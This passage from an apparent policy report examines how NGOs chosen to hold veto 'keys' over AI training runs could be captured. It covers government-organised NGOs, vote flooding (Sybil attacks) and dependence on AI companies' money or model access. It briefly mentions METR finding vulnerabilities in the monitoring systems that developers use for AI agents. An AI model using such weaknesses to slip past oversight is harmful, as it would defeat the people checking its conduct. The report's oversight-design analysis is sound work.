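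Written safeguards were scarce. MSI Integrity could obtain the rules of only 29 of the 41 participating countries, and just 14% of those had a conflict-of-interest policy for group members. Members could also have a financial reason to want a place, since attendance payments in Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo came to as much as $6,000 a year, more than three times the average income. All this predates EITI's current rules, and the figures may have improved since. But a government that wanted a friendly NGO in a keyholder seat could still use any of these methods, and reserving the seat for a certain type of organisation would attract the least attention.

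The Philippines had a better selection process. MSI Integrity's *Good Practices in Initial Outreach and Selection of Civil Society Representatives* describes how Bantay Kita, a national coalition of NGOs, first consulted more than 80 people at five regional meetings. A screening committee from the country's three main island groups then vetted the nominees, who could not have past or present ties to the mining, oil or gas industries. More than 65 people came to the selection meeting in January 2013, but there were ten nominees for ten places, so nobody needed to vote and the screening committee had in effect decided who was selected.

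### The institution's own staff

A secretariat can check a registration number or a set of accounts faster than a committee of diplomats, and it has no vote to protect. In CIVICUS's *The NGO Committee must be reformed*, Maithili Pai of ISHR argues that UN staff should have a larger role in assessing applications on technical grounds. By contrast, EITI's International Secretariat hosts the application form for NGO members but has no say in who is admitted.

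UN staff already have more influence than their formal role suggests. The head of the NGO Branch told the committee in May 2026 that the office does not make the final decision on any NGO's access. But the office does screen applications, and in 2019 it turned away the World Uyghur Congress, which campaigns for the Uyghurs of north-western China, before the committee saw its application. Viana David quotes a private letter in which staff said the organisation promoted an independent state on Chinese territory, contrary to the UN Charter. Because the committee made no recommendation, ECOSOC had nothing to overturn. The organisation also lacked the public record that an NGO deferred by diplomats for ten years could show a sympathetic government.

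Staff also have reason to prefer applicants who make their work easier. Most of the people MSI Integrity interviewed thought their national EITI secretariat was close to the government, and 77% of the secretariats it assessed were in government buildings. The International Secretariat told the researchers that it had not insisted on full internal rules at the outset, partly because arguments over procedure could distract countries from publishing their reports. That concern was reasonable, but an office with the same priorities would probably not choose an NGO known for refusing to sign.

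IANA's staff choose the volunteers who observe their work, which is tolerable when the volunteers only witness a scripted procedure. An applicant that staff rejected for a compute seat would need to be able to appeal to someone else. EITI had no suitable body for such appeals in 2015. Its secretariat had mediated some disputes, but MSI Integrity found that the secretariat lacked the independence and procedural fairness to hear complaints properly.

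### An independent panel

Pai's longer-term suggestions include handing UN accreditation to an independent expert body. Its members could come from outside government and NGOs, and they would hold no keys and be ineligible for a seat. The UN has no track record with such a panel, but similar appointments suggest where it would go wrong. When governments in the MSI Integrity study picked another organisation to choose the NGO representatives, the choice was only as independent as that organisation.

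ECOSOC's election of the next Committee on NGOs in April 2026 also shows a risk in letting regional groups nominate experts to a panel. ISHR's *Uncompetitive election lands 13 States with troubled relationship with civil society* reports that only 20 states stood for the 19 places, and that four of the five regional groups put forward exactly as many candidates as they had seats. CIVICUS rates 13 of the winners as having "closed" or "repressed" conditions for civil society at home. If the regional groups chose experts in the same way, governments that now defer their critics' applications could nominate experts who would reject them.

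The panel's designers would also have to create an appeals process. EITI's advisory group hears challenges to its own decisions, but a panel that did the same would rarely overturn them. A separate group could review the panel's decisions if the panel gave written reasons. Without those reasons, a rejected NGO would have to guess which allegation had decided the matter, as Il Cenacolo and CIRAC did.

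An independent panel is still the best of the four options for keyholder seats, as long as the other keyholders can't appoint most of its members. On a panel of five, for example, governments and companies could together name two members, NGOs could name two, and those four could agree on the fifth. NGOs could propose candidates, since they know who has stood up to a government or a funder, and staff could verify the documents. States could still object to an applicant, but they would have to submit evidence by a fixed date, after which the panel would decide even if they still had questions.

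## How do government-organised NGOs pass as independent?

A government-organised NGO, or GONGO, is registered as an NGO but created, led or directed by a government or ruling party. Even an honest panel would struggle to identify one if its papers were in order but its director took instructions from a ministry. The best-documented examples are Chinese groups with consultative status at the United Nations, because a team of journalists checked the whole list against public records.

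### Who founded it, and who runs it now

*What Is a GONGO?* (Naím, 2007) describes governments that fund and control NGOs, often secretly. Naím considers some of these groups benign or irrelevant, but many dangerous. The wives of Myanmar's top generals ran the Myanmar Women's Affairs Federation, which attacked the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. In 2004 an association of NGOs in Kyrgyzstan ran a national petition asking the president, who had been in power since 1991, to stand again.

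Naím's list also includes the National Endowment for Democracy, which supports democratic institutions abroad with money from the US government. Naím sat on its board and considers its directors completely independent, but asks why readers should take his word for it. He proposes an independent rating system for NGOs, modelled on credit rating agencies. Those agencies' high ratings for mortgage securities proved badly wrong in the financial crisis, a year after the column appeared.

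Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu (2019), in *Conceptualizing Government-Organized Non-Governmental Organizations*, start from two features of a GONGO: a government had it set up, and a government chooses its leaders. They argue that researchers have focused too much on how these groups began, because an organisation's origin is fixed but its ties to the state can grow or fade. From this they derive four types of GONGO.

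| | Strong government ties now | Weak government ties now |
|---|---|---|
| Government founded it | Prototypical GONGO, such as the Beijing NGO Association for International Exchanges | Spun-off GONGO, such as the March of Dimes in the United States |
| Others founded it | Government-influenced NGO, such as CARE in the UK | Grassroots NGO, such as Oxfam |

The March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio run from Franklin Roosevelt's White House and later became a separate charity working on birth defects. ECOSOC's founding test sorts applicants by whether a government founded them (the rows of this table), so the committee would exclude the March of Dimes if it applied the test strictly. A keyholder scheme needs to sort applicants by their current ties to government (the columns). This is harder because ties vary in strength, and Hasmath and colleagues leave how to measure them to later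 research.

An NGO's ties to government can also change with an election. Germany subsidises six political foundations, each close to one party. A foundation whose party is in opposition this year may be close to the government next year, so a gatekeeper would have to check again after admission.

Many GONGOs do useful work. Governments often create them to provide services that ministries can't or won't provide. Hasmath and colleagues cite a study of Azam, a Malaysian development and environmental group, which concluded that it could achieve its environmental goals even though two of its three objectives served the government. Some GONGOs also have a degree of autonomy. The China Youth Development Foundation, for example, has used its close links to the Communist Youth League to its own advantage. GONGOs tend to press for change in private, with officials they already know, where other NGOs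 would go to the newspapers. That may well get a clinic built sooner, but it is a poor qualification for holding a key. A GONGO that argued hard in private could still sign, and a keyholder has to be able to refuse the government in the vote itself.

### How journalists identified 59 GONGOs

In April 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published *China Targets*, an investigation with 42 media partners into how the Chinese government pursues its critics abroad. ICIJ looked at the 106 NGOs with UN consultative status based in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan, and classed 59 of them as government-organised.

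ICIJ's *Inside China Targets* explains the method. An NGO counted as a GONGO if it met at least one of three criteria:

- more than half its yearly funding came from the Chinese state
- a current government or party official held a leading position in it, such as director or secretary
- it made pro-China statements at the UN.

The reporters read each organisation's website in English and Chinese, and sometimes found state ties in the Chinese version that were missing from the English one. They searched archived copies for pages that had since disappeared. They compared leaders' names with biographies in the press and on Communist Party websites to find those with a second job. They also went through annual reports and financial statements.

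Officials held leading positions in 46 of the 59 organisations, and ten organisations got most of their money from the state. Twenty-eight met two or more criteria, and the other 31 met only one. Leadership and funding together account for between 46 and 56 organisations, so between three and 13 were listed only because of what they said at the UN.

An NGO that agrees with its government is a doubtful case, because the agreement may be sincere. A gatekeeper that rejected it for agreeing would be judging opinions, much as China does when it questions applicants about Taiwan. ICIJ reviewed hundreds of statements by Chinese NGOs and found none that criticised China, which is strong evidence about the group as a whole but weak evidence about any one NGO. Some may keep quiet out of fear. That wouldn't make them government-organised, but their votes on a training run would be no freer than those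 of NGOs that are.

The share of NGOs classed as GONGOs depends heavily on the definition. ISHR's *China and the UN Economic and Social Council* (2021) cites a 2015 Reuters investigation that classed 34 of 47 accredited NGOs (72%) from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau as GONGOs. ICIJ's figure ten years later was 56%. The lower share probably doesn't mean that Chinese NGOs have become more independent, because Reuters also counted groups led by former officials and groups supervised by a ministry or party body. Chinese law requires this supervision for every NGO, and ICIJ decided that it alone did not make an NGO a GONGO.

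ICIJ's most direct evidence of control, which falls outside its three criteria, is that 12 organisations let the party intervene in their decisions, for instance by approving large donations or the choice of leaders. An organisation whose leaders need a party's approval should not hold a civil-society seat, regardless of its finances. The 53 organisations that ICIJ found publicly pledging loyalty to the party are harder to judge, since a pledge may be a formality.

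### How they got through the paperwork

An NGO applying for consultative status sends the UN its constitution, accounts and registration certificate, along with a questionnaire on its links to governments, including any government officials on its board or executive team. The UN therefore asks for much of the information the reporters later looked up.

ICIJ does not report what the 59 groups wrote on their forms. Some may have concealed their government ties. Others may have declared them all and been admitted anyway, because ECOSOC's rules allow government-designated members and don't limit state funding, and because China sits on the committee that decides.

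The UN's human rights office told ICIJ that it could not start separating "authentic" from "non-authentic" NGOs, because the distinction would be unworkable and open to abuse. The worry about abuse is reasonable, because states at the UN already defer applications from their critics. ICIJ's reporters managed to make the distinction for 106 organisations, but it took them months and they needed colleagues who could read Chinese.

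Four things help a GONGO look independent on paper. The simplest is that its documents are genuine, because a ministry that wants an NGO to exist will register it promptly.

Leaders with second jobs are harder to spot. The secretary-general of one very active NGO was also the human rights director of the party's propaganda department, as a predecessor had been. An application might give only the person's title at the NGO. Even a truthful answer could omit the party post, because the questionnaire, as ICIJ describes it, covers government officials, and a party post is not formally a government one. ICIJ's own criterion counts only current officials, so it would miss a recently retired minister and would have missed the generals' wives in Myanmar.

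State money can reach a GONGO indirectly. Hasmath and colleagues report that Chinese GONGOs get most of their income from state grants and contracts, and some from "donations" by officials and government offices whose supervisors press them to give. In the accounts, an official's donation may look like any private gift. Foreign grants also reduce the state's share of the budget without changing who picks the director. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria had paid about 40% of its $800 million in China to GONGOs by the time it left in 2013.

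A rule rejecting any NGO that got more than half its money from the state would have caught only ten of ICIJ's 59, or 17%. It might have missed even those ten when they applied, because ICIJ counted funding they received after the UN admitted them. More of the 59 may have been mostly state-funded, if some published incomplete accounts or took disguised state money, but a gatekeeper would see the same accounts. A ban on serving officials in leading positions would have caught 46, or 78%.

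The fourth aid is coaching. China's foreign ministry said in 2020 that it had "vigorously supported and guided" Chinese NGOs to go abroad through the UN. Since 2021, provincial and city governments have run seminars and step-by-step online tutorials on how to apply for consultative status. The number of Chinese NGOs with that status has almost doubled since 2018.

Coaching makes it easier for a government to create many GONGOs, and it removes mistakes that might have exposed them. But a small NGO anywhere might want help with a UN application, so coaching does not prove that a government controls the applicant. A gatekeeper for keyholder seats could ask all applicants to name anyone who helped prepare their applications, and look more closely at those a government helped.

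### What they did with their access

The number of Chinese NGOs on the UN Human Rights Council's speakers' lists rose from three in 2018 to 33 in 2024, when their names appeared about 300 times. The most active was the China Society for Human Rights Studies, which has had consultative status since 1998 and appeared more than 300 times between 2018 and 2024. Three of its top leaders hold positions in the Communist Party, according to ICIJ.

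These numbers matter because only about ten NGOs get to speak when the Council adopts its periodic review of a country's human rights record. Places on the list go to whoever signs up first, according to ISHR. At the session on China in March 2019, 15 of the first 20 organisations on the list could be considered GONGOs, by ISHR's count, as could six of the ten that spoke. ICIJ counted five out of ten at the equivalent session in 2024. The news agency AFP, which attended that review, put the pro-government share at more than half in *China deploys army of fake NGOs at UN to intimidate critics* (2025). One speaker, representing both the Beijing Crafts Council and the China Ethnic Minority Association, praised China's support for handicrafts, then told critics not to "smear our efforts".

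ICIJ and its partners also interviewed 15 activists and lawyers who said suspected proxies for the Chinese government, including people from Chinese NGOs, had watched or harassed them. In March 2024, several activists were too afraid of reprisals against their families to enter the UN's grounds, so a group of 15 met the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, at ISHR's office nearby. Shortly before Türk arrived, four people came uninvited and said they were from the "Guangdong Human Rights Association". Two Uyghur activists who went outside later reported that someone in a van appeared to photograph them.

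ISHR identified one of the visitors as a woman who had spoken at the Council days earlier for the China Society for Human Rights Studies. She told ICIJ that she couldn't remember whether she had gone to the office. The UN human rights office raised the incident with the Chinese government but left it out of the UN's annual report on reprisals because the information did not fully meet the threshold. ISHR both made the identification and supplied the speaker data behind ICIJ's counts, so the two organisations' findings don't independently confirm each other. In an older case, UN security removed a member of a Chinese GONGO from the premises after the person photographed the activist Ti-Anna Wang without her consent during a Council session.

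Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, did not directly answer ICIJ's questions about the NGOs, but wrote that China had contributed "constructively to global human rights governance". The China Society for Human Rights Studies did not reply to detailed questions, but a representative said by telephone, "We are simply an academic institution." A political party can run an academic institution, so this answer doesn't show that the society is independent.

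A captured keyholder could do similar harm without casting a decisive vote. It would receive the same confidential information about workloads as the other keyholders, and it could tell its government how they intended to vote.

### Flooding a vote

Large numbers of GONGOs are more dangerous when NGOs elect their own representatives. If the 106 organisations that ICIJ studied each had one vote to choose a single keyholder, the 59 government-linked groups would have 56% of the votes. They would win if they voted together, and would still win if five of them voted for the other side.

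Electing three keyholders at once would not necessarily help. If every NGO had three votes, the 59 could take all three seats. Under a proportional system such as the single transferable vote, a candidate would need 27 of the 106 votes to be sure of a seat, so the 59 could fill two seats and the other 47 could elect one independent NGO. But if the government behind the 59 were among the six colluders in the nine-seat example, those two seats would bring the colluders to eight signatures. The independent NGO could then stop them only if the rules required all nine.

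However, the majority depends on the doubtful cases. Without the groups that ICIJ listed only for their statements, the bloc would shrink to between 46 and 56. At 56 it would still win, but at 46 it would have 43% of the votes and lose to a united opposition.

Flooding would also have less effect in a worldwide electorate. Thousands of NGOs have consultative status, and in an electorate of 5,000 the 59 would have just over 1% of the votes. Flooding works best in small constituencies, such as a seat reserved for one country or region, and where few independent NGOs vote. EITI's civil-society constituency has regional votes of this kind. An attacker needs only one more organisation than its opponents can bring, and governments can register new ones faster than volunteers can found them.

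Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, introduced the term in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*, on networks without a central operator. Such networks guard against faulty or hostile computers by spreading each task over several machines, on the assumption that most of them work correctly. An attacker who joins under many names may control most of the machines that are supposed to check one another. Douceur showed that, under realistic conditions, a network can rule this out only if a trusted authority certifies that each identity belongs to a different party.

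A k-of-n rule has the same weakness, since three keys held by three NGOs protect nobody if one government directs all three. But Douceur's remedy is harder to apply to NGOs, because the state that registers an NGO is usually the one that certifies it exists, and that state may be the attacker. A GONGO is also a real organisation with its own office, staff and bank account, rather than a false name. A gatekeeper would therefore have to certify that each applicant has a different controller, and could then limit how many votes or seats any one controller gets.

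### Using an NGO that someone else founded

A government may not need to create an NGO to use one. In the Qatargate affair, which became public in December 2022, Belgian prosecutors are investigating claims that Qatar and Morocco tried to influence the European Parliament's decisions. The Brussels Times' *Brussels indictment chamber to review Qatargate* reports the allegation that both countries exerted pressure through Antonio Panzeri, an Italian former member of the Parliament, and his NGO, Fight Impunity. Fight Impunity is not a GONGO in the strict sense, because a politician rather than a government founded it. If the allegation is true, it belongs with the government-influenced NGOs in Hasmath and colleagues' table.

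As of late September 2026 the case was still under investigation. Euronews (2025) reported that Francesco Giorgi, a parliamentary assistant who had worked for Panzeri, had admitted taking bribes. Giorgi's partner Eva Kaili, a former vice-president of the Parliament, denies all the charges, and in October 2026 she called the affair a judicial scandal, according to Newpost's *Εύα Καϊλή* (2026). In February 2026 the Brussels Court of Appeal rejected most of the defendants' objections and let the investigation continue, but LaPresse's report on the ruling (2026) leaves open whether there will be a trial. Part of the case in Italy looks weaker, since Brussels Signal's *Italian court to dismiss its final part of Qatargate investigation* (2025) reported that prosecutors in Milan were about to ask for its dismissal, having found no evidence that a company linked to Panzeri had laundered bribes.

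Fight Impunity had a former European commissioner, Dimitris Avramopoulos, on its board. Prosecutors say it paid him about €73,000 (Cuomo, *Qatargate*, 2026). Belgium issued a warrant for his arrest, which Euronews reported in June (*Belgium issues arrest warrant for ex-commissioner Avramopoulos*, 2026). The Belgian authorities cancelled it after he agreed to testify, and police questioned him for two days in September (Euractiv, *Qatargate : la police belge interroge un ancien commissaire grec*, 2026). Avramopoulos says his contacts with Giorgi were only about the NGO's work and denies knowing of Panzeri's other activities. He also points to an opinion he signed against Qatar's request for visa-free travel.

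Whatever the courts decide, the case shows that a gatekeeper can learn little from an NGO's founder and board. ECOSOC's founding test would not have excluded Fight Impunity, since no government established it. A ban on serving officials would not have applied to Panzeri, who had left the Parliament, and having a former commissioner on the board would have made the NGO look more credible. The useful evidence would have been bank records and messages, which police can demand but an admissions panel usually can't. A panel could at least require applicants to name the source of every large payment and let an outside auditor check the answers. In June 2026 a European Commission official told Euractiv that the Commission had not examined the NGO's activities, because that was a matter for the Belgian authorities.

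## When does money from a government or a technology company make an NGO dependent?

An NGO that no government created can still vote as a government, company or donor wishes if it can't afford to lose their money. Funding dependence means that losing a funder would force the organisation to close or change its positions. The funder's share of the budget is only a rough guide to dependence. If an NGO gets 40% of its budget from one company and has savings equal to six months' spending, the savings would cover the loss of that company's money for 15 months, perhaps long enough to find another donor. An NGO that gets 20% from one ministry and has no savings would have to start cutting staff almost at once if the ministry stopped paying.

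### How money changes an organisation

The most obvious way for a funder to control an NGO is to threaten to stop paying. Some governments do this openly by attaching conditions to their grants. The Mexico City policy, for example, requires foreign NGOs that take US health aid to agree not to perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with money from elsewhere. Republican presidents have applied the policy since 1984, and Donald Trump reinstated it in January 2025.

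Private threats are harder to prove, and funders seldom need to make them. Staff can guess what would annoy a funder and leave it out of a report or ask a colleague to tone it down. This self-censorship leaves no letter or contract for a gatekeeper to find, and the funder may never learn of it.

Funders also influence what an NGO works on. A company can fund research on AI in schools but none on its own market power, without altering what any report says. After a few years, the NGO employs several experts on classrooms and nobody who can assess a training run. If it then holds a key, it might follow the other keyholders because it has no way to check them.

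Money also affects which NGOs survive. Suppose that 20 NGOs work on AI policy, half of them friendly to a certain company and half critical. The company funds eight of the friendly ones and two of the critics, and the other ten close for lack of money. The friendly share has risen from half to four fifths, although no NGO has changed its position. A gatekeeper that examined each survivor separately would find sincere people and no threats from the company, so it would need to check who funds the whole field to notice the problem.

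### Google and New America

The best-known dispute over a technology company's funding of a think tank began in June 2017, when the European Commission fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking antitrust rules. Barry Lynn, who ran the Open Markets programme on monopolies at New America in Washington, published a statement praising the fine. Google had given New America more than $21 million, according to Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017). A couple of days after the statement, New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn they would have to part ways. Nearly ten full-time employees also had to leave.

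Slaughter called the claim that Google had lobbied for Lynn's removal "absolutely false". Hackett reported in *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* (2017) that she blamed his refusal to follow New America's standards of openness and collegiality. Google told Hackett that it respected the independence of the groups it supports, including their personnel decisions, and would keep funding New America. Another executive at the think tank said the separation was a mutual decision.

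Members of Lynn's team disagreed. One of them, Sarah Miller, told Axios that Slaughter had told Lynn about a message from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and a donor himself. The Week's *Google-funded New America Foundation cuts Google critic* also quotes an earlier email in which Slaughter told Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and asked him to think about "how you are imperiling funding for others".

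Even if Google never asked for anything, as Slaughter maintained, her email is evidence of dependence, because in it the president of New America weighed a colleague's work against a grant that had not yet arrived. Checking whether an NGO has ever publicly opposed its largest funder would not be enough to qualify it as a keyholder, since New America would have passed that test on the day Lynn's statement appeared. The gatekeeper should also find out what happened to the person who wrote the criticism, and could do so by interviewing former staff.

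### AI companies as donors

The OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American non-profits in December 2025. The recipients' work includes technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025). The average grant was about $195,000, which could be most of a local charity's budget, but few local charities would apply to be keyholders.

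The money the foundation has not yet given away may matter more. Its stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $130 billion, so the grants came to about 0.03% of it. Private foundations in the United States must generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion here. But *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation and has no minimum to meet. It also shares all but one of its board members with the company. An NGO that hopes for a grant may avoid criticising OpenAI before it has received any money, and its accounts would not show why. A gatekeeper could at least ask applicants about grants they have requested or are discussing.

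Company money also funds political campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In February and July 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million in total to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic describes the group as nonpartisan and restricts the money to public education and policy work, so none of it can go towards electing a candidate (Anthropic, 2026). Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It started with $100 million to fight AI regulation, according to a newsletter summary on Longterm Wiki. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

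Sincere agreement with Anthropic would not make Public First Action a suitable judge of Anthropic's training runs, and neither does the ban on election spending, which prevents one obvious misuse of the money. An NGO that wants strict rules for AI can depend on an AI company as much as one that wants none, so its views on regulation are a poor test of its independence.

Some gifts come as products or services instead of cash. MATS, a non-profit that trains AI-safety researchers, lists $120,000 worth of access to OpenAI's products on its *Financial Transparency* page, dated March 2026. The sum is small, and MATS disclosed it voluntarily, but a disclosure form that covered only cash would have left it out.

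### Donors who own shares in AI companies

METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, has a stricter policy than most. According to METR, it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by their employees. It does use large amounts of free model access. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a forum post by METR's founder, describes a looser rule under which lab employees other than senior decision-makers could donate, as long as their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

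A ban on donations from an AI company's employees would still allow donations from its investors. METR has received money from Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn largely finances. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first big funding round, worth $124 million, with Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz as participants. Moskovitz's fortune supplies much of the money that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving distributes.

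Coefficient Giving is a major donor to Epoch AI, whose data on the world's AI chips informs much of the debate over compute. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, including one grant of $22.7 million. METR seems to draw on a wider group of donors. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

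None of this shows that an investor has asked a grantee to treat Anthropic leniently. Some of these donors want AI development to slow down, which could cost them money as shareholders. Tallinn, for example, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025 so that he would not profit from it personally. But if that vehicle funds grants, the amount available still rises and falls with Anthropic's value.

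The main danger for a keyholder scheme is that several seats could share the same conflict of interest. Three NGOs with different donors may all hesitate over the same workload if those donors all own shares in the same developer. The 14% chance of finding at least one corrupt NGO among three, calculated earlier for a 7-of-9 rule, assumed that each NGO's honesty was independent of the others'. A gatekeeper would need to ask large donors what they own, as well as who they are. Many would object, and a wealthy donor can easily give to someone who asks fewer questions.

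### When a company asks who funds its critics

OpenAI has used the courts to put such questions to its critics. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that the recipients saw the demands as too broad and intimidating. All the subpoenas came out of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who is now a competitor.

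The subpoena sent to Encode, a small AI policy group, asked for any documents on Musk's role in founding the group. It also asked for communications with Musk and with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. A sheriff's deputy delivered it to Encode's Nathan Calvin at home during dinner. Calvin said the documents did not exist, according to an account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, a California AI safety bill that later became law.

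OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the company was trying to silence anyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said Encode had taken Musk's side early in the lawsuit, and OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that companies routinely use sheriffs to serve subpoenas, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary also described the effort as exposing conflicts of interest.

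OpenAI had some basis for questioning Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. If Musk had secretly set up the group, a court would want to know, and so would anyone choosing keyholders. A connection to Musk is less obvious for other critics. The San Francisco Foundation, a charity that makes local grants, told NBC it had spoken out because OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose.

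Answering even a fair question from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can strain an organisation with a handful of staff. Encode had nothing to hand over but still had to respond to the demand, probably with a lawyer's help. A keyholder company could use the same method against an NGO that had just refused its workload. The panel that admits NGOs could reduce this risk by asking every applicant about its funders in advance, using the same form, and keeping the answers where the other keyholders could not demand them.

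### Depending on a company for access

An evaluator that refuses a company's money may still need the company's permission to do its work. Outside organisations that test frontier models need to see unreleased systems and internal records, which only the developer can show them. If OpenAI withdraws access to its models, an evaluator can't get that access elsewhere, whereas it could, at least in principle, replace a lost donor.

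Anthropic recognised part of this problem when it announced in October 2026 that METR staff would get "employee-like access". It wants evaluators to be independent, which it defines in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) confirms that six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Сизов reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that their tools roughly match those of Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company encourages its staff to talk to the METR evaluators as they would to colleagues.

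OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's assessment protocols cover conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and publication, among other things.

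The terms differ a good deal between evaluators. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statements about its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with tools close to those of Anthropic's risk team | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
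| What the company may keep out | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions weakened its conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something its staff had said | Which access it requested and did not get, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

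Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can redact them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see that evidence was missing and how much it mattered, but they couldn't judge it for themselves. A keyholder that refused a workload because of evidence it couldn't publish would also struggle to explain its vote.

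Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted more control than this. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters report that both were seeking strict limits on publication until at least 5 October. The month before, both had promised to let evaluators work freely. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before make their own decisions about publishing, but that it can require newcomers to get its approval until they understand its models. According to OpenAI, it takes out secret details but does not seek a veto over a report as a whole. The parties also discussed forbidding evaluators to work at two labs at once, which would protect trade secrets but leave an evaluator more dependent on the one lab that admitted it.

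Money plays little part in these arrangements. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides desks and devices. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will publish its first findings while negotiating for the access it needs for the second assessment. It has some protection because it can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

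Apollo has already disagreed publicly with OpenAI over access. The pilot it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) was to cover training, testing and internal use. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo's agreement allows it to describe its limits in public, and the complaint suggests that Apollo did not feel too dependent on OpenAI to criticise it.

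Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI-safety research group Nightingale, objected to the OpenAI programme from the start. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI answered that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

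METR refuses money from AI companies, but it has been unusually frank about how relying on them for access affects its judgement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies showed it internal models and non-public information, and each could leave the exercise without anyone outside finding out. METR says its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report, but its account still describes self-censorship.

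Access may also affect what METR studies. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its evaluation reports since 2023, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three were about Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download. METR does publish unwelcome findings about its partners, such as the new vulnerabilities its staff found in 2026 in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. But both companies had invited the tests, and a company that expected worse results might not have.

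A keyholder scheme could avoid some of this by entitling every keyholder to the same information about a workload, so that a developer couldn't reward a friendly NGO with a better briefing. Private agreements would still be a problem, because if METR held a key and refused an Anthropic training run, Anthropic could end the separate arrangement that lets METR's staff into its offices. Barring every NGO with such an arrangement would be simple, but it would exclude METR and Transluce, which have rare experience of examining frontier models from the inside. The scheme could instead forbid developers to cut off access in response to a vote, but a developer could always give another reason for doing so.

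Legal duties would help more than promises. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Covered developers could no longer go without an auditor, but they would still commission the audits, and an auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to please the developer.

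### Grants from democratic governments

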